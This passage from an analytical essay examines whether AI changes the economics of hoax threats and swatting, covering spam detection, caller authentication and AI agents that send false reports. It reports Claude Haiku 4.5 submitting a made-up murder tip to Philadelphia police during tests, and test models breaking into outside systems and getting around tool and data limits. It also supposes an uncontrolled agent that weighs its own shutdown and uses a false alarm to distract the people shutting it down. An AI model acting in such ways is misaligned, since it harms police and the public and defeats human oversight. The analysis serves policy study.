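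One reason for these drops is that AI-written phishing resembles legitimate email more closely than older phishing does. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found this by comparing the texts. The resemblance matters less for hoaxes, because a hoax has to be recognizable as a threat to cause alarm. Responders need to know whether the threat is false, and none of these tests measured whether filters can tell.

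The closest parallel to a hoax wave is from 2017, when opponents of a US government hotline for reporting crimes by immigrants flooded it with spam. Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, grouped 5,164 of the hotline's call logs by meaning and found that topic alone was enough to identify much of the spam, such as reports of extraterrestrials. They warned that language models might produce false reports that resemble true ones. Swatters have always tried to make their reports sound real, so AI changes less for a police dispatcher than it would have for the hotline's staff.

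All ten of Chen and colleagues' detectors were also text-focused, and the researchers acknowledge that the detectors lacked signals a working filter would have. The results therefore mainly show how detectors handle text, which is the evidence AI can change most easily.

### How much spam AI writes

Spammers have already adopted AI on a large scale. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to analyze malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They could not know for certain whether AI had written a given message, so they calibrated their AI detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT appeared, when almost nobody could have used a language model for spam. By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam and about 14% of the emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain money.

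Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) includes examples of emails that were reworded versions of a single message. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategy.

Barracuda had detected these emails, so its filters were still catching AI-written spam in large numbers. The study could not include spam that the filters missed, and AI may have written a larger share of it.

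We also can't tell from AI's share of spam whether the total grew. That share could reach half simply because spammers stopped writing messages themselves. Call volumes give only a rough idea of growth. Altwlkany and colleagues report that scam and telemarketing calls to Americans rose by 15.6% in 2025. *RoboKA* cites a figure of nearly 4.4 billion robocalls of all kinds, including legitimate reminders, for December 2024, and the number apparently fell to 4.1 billion a year later. Neither change looks like the result of a sudden collapse in cost. Sceptics would expect no such collapse, since these channels were already cheap.

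### Caller authentication and calls from abroad

Phone companies check callers mostly by how their calls are delivered. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, requires them to sign calls digitally under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which works the same way whether the voice is human or synthetic. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the company that puts a call onto an internet-based network attaches a signature and a grade of A, B or C, which indicates how much it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number. The receiving company verifies the signature and can use it in deciding whether to block or label the call.

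But the signature verifies only the phone number, not the caller's story. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that Purgatory made its university calls from Google Voice numbers. Google Voice had issued those numbers, so a system that detects false numbers would not necessarily have flagged them.

Many calls also arrive without a signature. The system works only on internet-based networks, and a call loses its signature when it crosses an older link, as *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains. According to TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, the largest American carriers signed 85% of the calls between them in 2025, but smaller carriers signed only 17.5%. TNS puts the share at 13% for the smaller carriers' VoIP calls, the type that swatters favour.

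The American system also cannot fully authenticate calls from abroad. In the honeypot study, 90% of calls displayed a number from the same country as the target, and the researchers take this as a sign that many callers were faking local numbers. Italy has responded by rejecting foreign calls that display Italian numbers. Its operators have blocked an average of 7.5 million a day since November 2025, Altwlkany and colleagues report. In October 2025, the FCC proposed telling Americans which calls come from abroad and considering foreign origin when blocking calls.

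It is unclear how much of the problem such measures would reach. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that about half of the suspicious calls followed by the American phone industry's tracing group in 2020 led abroad, and that the share had fallen by 2025. The group traces only a sample, which may not represent illegal calls in general, let alone hoaxes.

Blocking is even less useful for emergency lines. Under the FCC's rules, a phone company may block a call to 911 only if it knows without a doubt that the call is unlawful. A company could block a suspicious robocall to a school office, but it would almost never be that certain about a call from a stranger reporting a gunman.

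### What a wrong match costs

The rule for 911 is strict because people could die if a filter removes a real threat. The emailed pipe-bomb threat that sat in a junk folder in Georgia for a weekend was a hoax, but a real warning could have sat there just as long.

Every filter trades one kind of error against another. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), one language model caught 98% of spam text messages but let through only 47% of legitimate ones. A threat filter has to let through a much larger share of real threats, which means letting through many hoaxes too.

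In the earlier example, an officer's visit cost $500, a full response cost $30,000, and a real attack did $100 million of harm if nobody responded. Suppose the officer discovers nine out of ten real attacks, so that sending only an officer to a real attack costs $10 million on average. For comparison, suppose deleting a spam email saves its recipient one cent's worth of time and losing a genuine email costs $10.

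| Use of the filter | Saved if right | Lost if wrong | Worthwhile if genuine messages are fewer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete spam | 1 cent | $10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Delete a threat unread | $500 | $100 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Send an officer instead of a full response | $29,500 | $10 million | 1 in 340 |

If 1 in 10,000 threats is real, real threats would have to be 20 times rarer among the deleted messages than among all threats. A filter that deleted 90% of hoaxes could therefore delete at most about 4.5% of real threats.

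Nobody could show that a filter was that safe. Even if it made no mistakes in testing, it would have to correctly identify about 66 real threats before anyone could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 4.5%. American schools receive little more than one real threat a year, so collecting 66 would take over half a century. This rules out deleting threats unread, whether or not AI wrote them.

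Lowering the response requires much less certainty, and varied wording could do harm here. Suppose a hoaxer threatens 100 schools, each school evacuates unless it learns of a match, and matching identical text identifies 90 of the 100 messages. If AI varies the wording and only 60 match, another 30 schools evacuate, at an extra cost of $885,000. The hoaxer's chance of emptying any given school rises from 10% to 40%. The percentages are invented, but they show how AI could make a hoax more rewarding without making any one message more convincing.

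The costs also leave out people elsewhere who need help. Connor, Crooks and Shandler (2026) point out in *Over-reliant and underprepared* that responders sent to a swatting may have farther to travel to a real emergency.

Senders have a reason to vary the wording only where matching already works, which may be why the Vermont caller did not bother.

### Records that nobody combines

In the United States, matching often fails even without AI. In the APCO survey of call-centre staff, 277 of the 766 respondents (36%) said that no central body tracked their swatting incidents, and 445 (58%) wanted a national threat database. The Public Safety Threat Alliance supports such a database, as one would expect of an information-sharing organization, but the failure it describes has little to do with wording or voices. A swatter can target five neighbouring counties from the same internet number, and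 no call centre will make the connection until armed officers have arrived.

Call centres also file swatting under different labels, such as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines", so even a search of pooled records could miss related cases. When a centre is short of staff, call takers move on to the next emergency without recording the technical details. A shared database would need only the phone numbers and times to link the calls made to the five counties, and rewriting the script with a language model does not change these.

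## What changes when an AI agent sends the false report itself?

The sceptics' argument assumes that the sender fears arrest. An AI agent, a system that acts by itself, cannot go to prison, so the expected penalty can deter false reports only if it falls on someone else. Who that would be depends on whether the agent sent the report by mistake, on a user's order, or while running outside anyone's control. The best-documented case so far is a mistake.

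### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model from the AI company Anthropic, sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia Police Department website that collects them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Writing as a witness, the model described "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, at around the time of the killing, and asked the police to get in touch.

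Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On a page that asks for tips, sending one is an obvious task. The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A false police tip is arguably destructive, so a broad reading would have prohibited it. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) adds that the form had no name or contact details, which is consistent with the ban on entering personal data but made the request to get in touch pointless.

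The police website flagged the tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and made the case public before Anthropic published its account, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* shows.

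That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), names none of the organizations involved. It lists four kinds of unintended action: submitting sensitive forms when Claude should not have, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's test models had also sent the US State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed.

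The Philadelphia case shows that a false report does not require someone who wants to deceive the police. Neither fear of punishment nor any of the usual motives played a part. The model had no grudge or audience, and it did not need the police to react. It included a real local street name, although nobody had asked it to make a false report convincing.

The case is weak evidence about hoax threats, though, because the tip was a single message that threatened nobody, described no emergency and took up no detective's time. The harm could have been greater on a different website, such as that of the South Korean emergency service that received the Gwangmyeong Station message.

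### How often agents might do this by mistake

The number of mistakes depends on how many tasks agents perform and how often they go wrong, not on how many people want to cause trouble. Suppose agents submit a billion web forms a year and one in ten million is a false emergency report. That would be 100 false reports a year, compared with at least about 1,800 swatting incidents in the APCO survey. The error rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

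Incidents during tests may not be a good guide to how agents behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real use when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The models that most often misstated the purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

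If the same is true of Claude, customers' agents would send fewer false reports per task than Anthropic's internal exercises suggest. But Haiku faced no warning or obstacle when it filled in the tip form, so the comparison is loose. Testing before release did not prevent the tip either. Nine months before the tip, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, which covers the model's safety when it works autonomously.

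### Who pays for a mistake

The penalty could fall on the developer that trained the model, the operator that runs it in a product, or the user who gives it a task. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was all three, so responsibility was clear once the company had found the tip. It would be less clear if a small company had built the agent on another firm's model and a customer had given it the task.

Companies probably respond to an expected penalty at least as predictably as teenagers do. Suppose a company expects its agents to send ten false reports a year, and each traced report costs it $50,000 in compensation and lost business. If each report has a 1% chance of being traced, the expected cost is $5,000 a year, too little to justify spending much on prevention. At 80%, it is $400,000. So the chance of attribution matters here too, although it deters whoever writes the agent's instructions.

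The developer may be the only one able to trace the report. In Philadelphia, the police had an anonymous message in a spam folder and no reason to look into it. Anthropic had the records, but it has been slow to find incidents. In July 2026, it reviewed transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found that models had broken into outside organizations' systems, in some cases as early as April. It missed a set of transcripts in that review and found another break-in among them in August.

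| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Earliest break-ins found in the first review | April 2026 | July 2026 | Anthropic |
| First visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | Curi and colleagues |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | ABC News |

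The volume of records explains some of the delay. After the August discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first scan flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at one a minute would have taken a person more than 150,000 hours, so Anthropic had Claude read them. The company published the results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. The search either did not include that transcript or missed it.

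Because so much depends on the developer, a company that reports its own mistakes could end up worse off than one that doesn't look for them. Suppose owning up costs $50,000 and a company that stays silent has a 5% chance of being exposed. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment is above $1 million. The chance may well be higher, because many employees can see the records and any of them could talk.

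In October the White House said it was "not optional" for AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to do so. Private lawsuits are another possible penalty. ABC News reports that one is already under way against OpenAI over agents that allegedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

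Once a developer knows about a problem, it can stop its agents far more thoroughly than police can stop hoaxers. According to Stan, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests, which prevents every model in those tests from sending anything to a real police force, whereas an arrest stops only one caller. Shutting off an agent prevents it from sending false reports but doesn't deter it, which is enough when the reports are mistakes.

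### When a user orders the hoax

If a user tells an agent to send a false report, the user is the sender, and the sceptics' argument applies almost unchanged. The user can still go to prison, so it does not matter that the agent cannot feel fear.

An agent reduces the effort and nerve a hoaxer needs. He doesn't have to speak to anyone, and he can be asleep when the report goes out. He might also claim that the agent acted by mistake, an excuse the Philadelphia case makes more believable. The US federal law on hoaxes requires intent to convey false information, so a prosecutor would have to show what the user had asked the agent to do. The AI provider's records of his requests could confirm or disprove his excuse.

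### Refusals and account bans

A hoaxer who uses an AI agent faces obstacles that a hoaxer with only an email account did not. The model may refuse to write or send the threat, and the AI company may close the account of somebody who keeps asking. Both obstacles raise the effort e in the formula.

Suppose that a model refuses 95% of requests for a hoax, that the company bans a user after three refusals, and that a replacement account costs $5 in time and money. Each account then has a 14% chance of success, so a sender needs about seven accounts on average. The six replacements cost him $30, more than the $18 of effort and nerve that AI saved in the earlier example, so he would do better to make the hoax himself. But if the model refused only half of such requests, replacements would cost him only about 70 cents on average.

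Published tests give some reason to doubt that models reliably refuse harmful requests when operating a computer, which they must do to submit a form. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some computer-use settings. The models had knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes "in small ways", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Small help matters more with hoaxes because one submitted form is a complete false report, whereas someone who gets a little help towards a chemical weapon still has nearly all of the work to do.

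These tests did not measure how often models refuse to send hoaxes, and the refusal rate probably depends on the type of hoax. A false witness report is harder to refuse than a bomb threat because it reads like a true report, and a model cannot check whether the user really heard shots.

Refusals also do little against hoaxes that need only one written message, because the sender pays the $30 once and can reuse the message for any number of schools. They are a bigger obstacle when the model has to take part in every hoax, by holding a live conversation with a dispatcher or researching each target. AI adds most to what a hoaxer could already do in these cases, so refusals are more useful than the ease of writing a bomb threat would suggest.

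Bans can come too late, because a company must first notice the misuse and a hoaxer can finish in one evening. Anthropic banned the hacker who used Claude Code for extortion, but only after he had reached at least 17 organizations.

### Models that anyone can download

None of this restrains someone who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer. No company sees his requests or can close his account, and people can retrain such models to stop refusing requests. Banning him from a commercial service may therefore only move him to another tool.

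How much a hoaxer loses by switching to a downloadable model depends on the task. Almost any language model can write a bomb threat, so downloadable models make refusals nearly irrelevant for emailed threats. Holding a convincing conversation with a dispatcher is harder, because the software has to understand speech and reply within a second or two. Refusals can still stop some would-be hoaxers who lack the equipment or patience to set that up, but their number should shrink as downloadable models improve and become easier to use.

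A sender who uses a downloadable model still has to deliver the hoax, and his phone company or mail provider can close his account or help the police trace him.

### Agents that nobody controls

An agent could also run where no developer, operator or user can stop it, for instance on computers it had broken into. Nobody has publicly traced a hoax wave to such an agent. If police did, they could have its computers switched off, but there would be nobody to imprison unless a person had released the agent on purpose.

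Shutdown could still deter an agent with long-term goals, because the agent could not pursue them after being switched off. In the formula, F would be the value of everything it expected to achieve by continuing to run. If an agent secretly earned $1,000 a day and expected to go on for 100 days, shutdown would cost it $100,000. A hoax that raised the chance of discovery by one percentage point would then cost it $1,000 on average, while the usual price for a hoax that closes a school is about $75. Such an agent would have good reason not to send hoaxes, since they make police and phone companies look for the sender.

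This reasoning fails in some situations. An agent with copies on many separate computers loses little when investigators find one, unless that copy leads them to the others. An agent that is about to be shut down has nothing left to protect, and might use a false alarm to distract the people shutting it down or to get them out of a building. Extortion could also bring in much more than $75. The ransom demand of March 2026 was for $10,000, which would be worth a 1% risk in this example if the target were at least 10% likely to pay.

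Deterrence by shutdown also requires an agent that plans beyond its current task, and the known incidents show little sign of that. Anthropic described the models in its cybersecurity incidents as reckless in pursuing their assigned tasks, and found no attempt to conceal their actions. The prospect of a search would not deter an agent like that. It would also have no particular reason to send a hoax unless its task involved one, as it did in Philadelphia.
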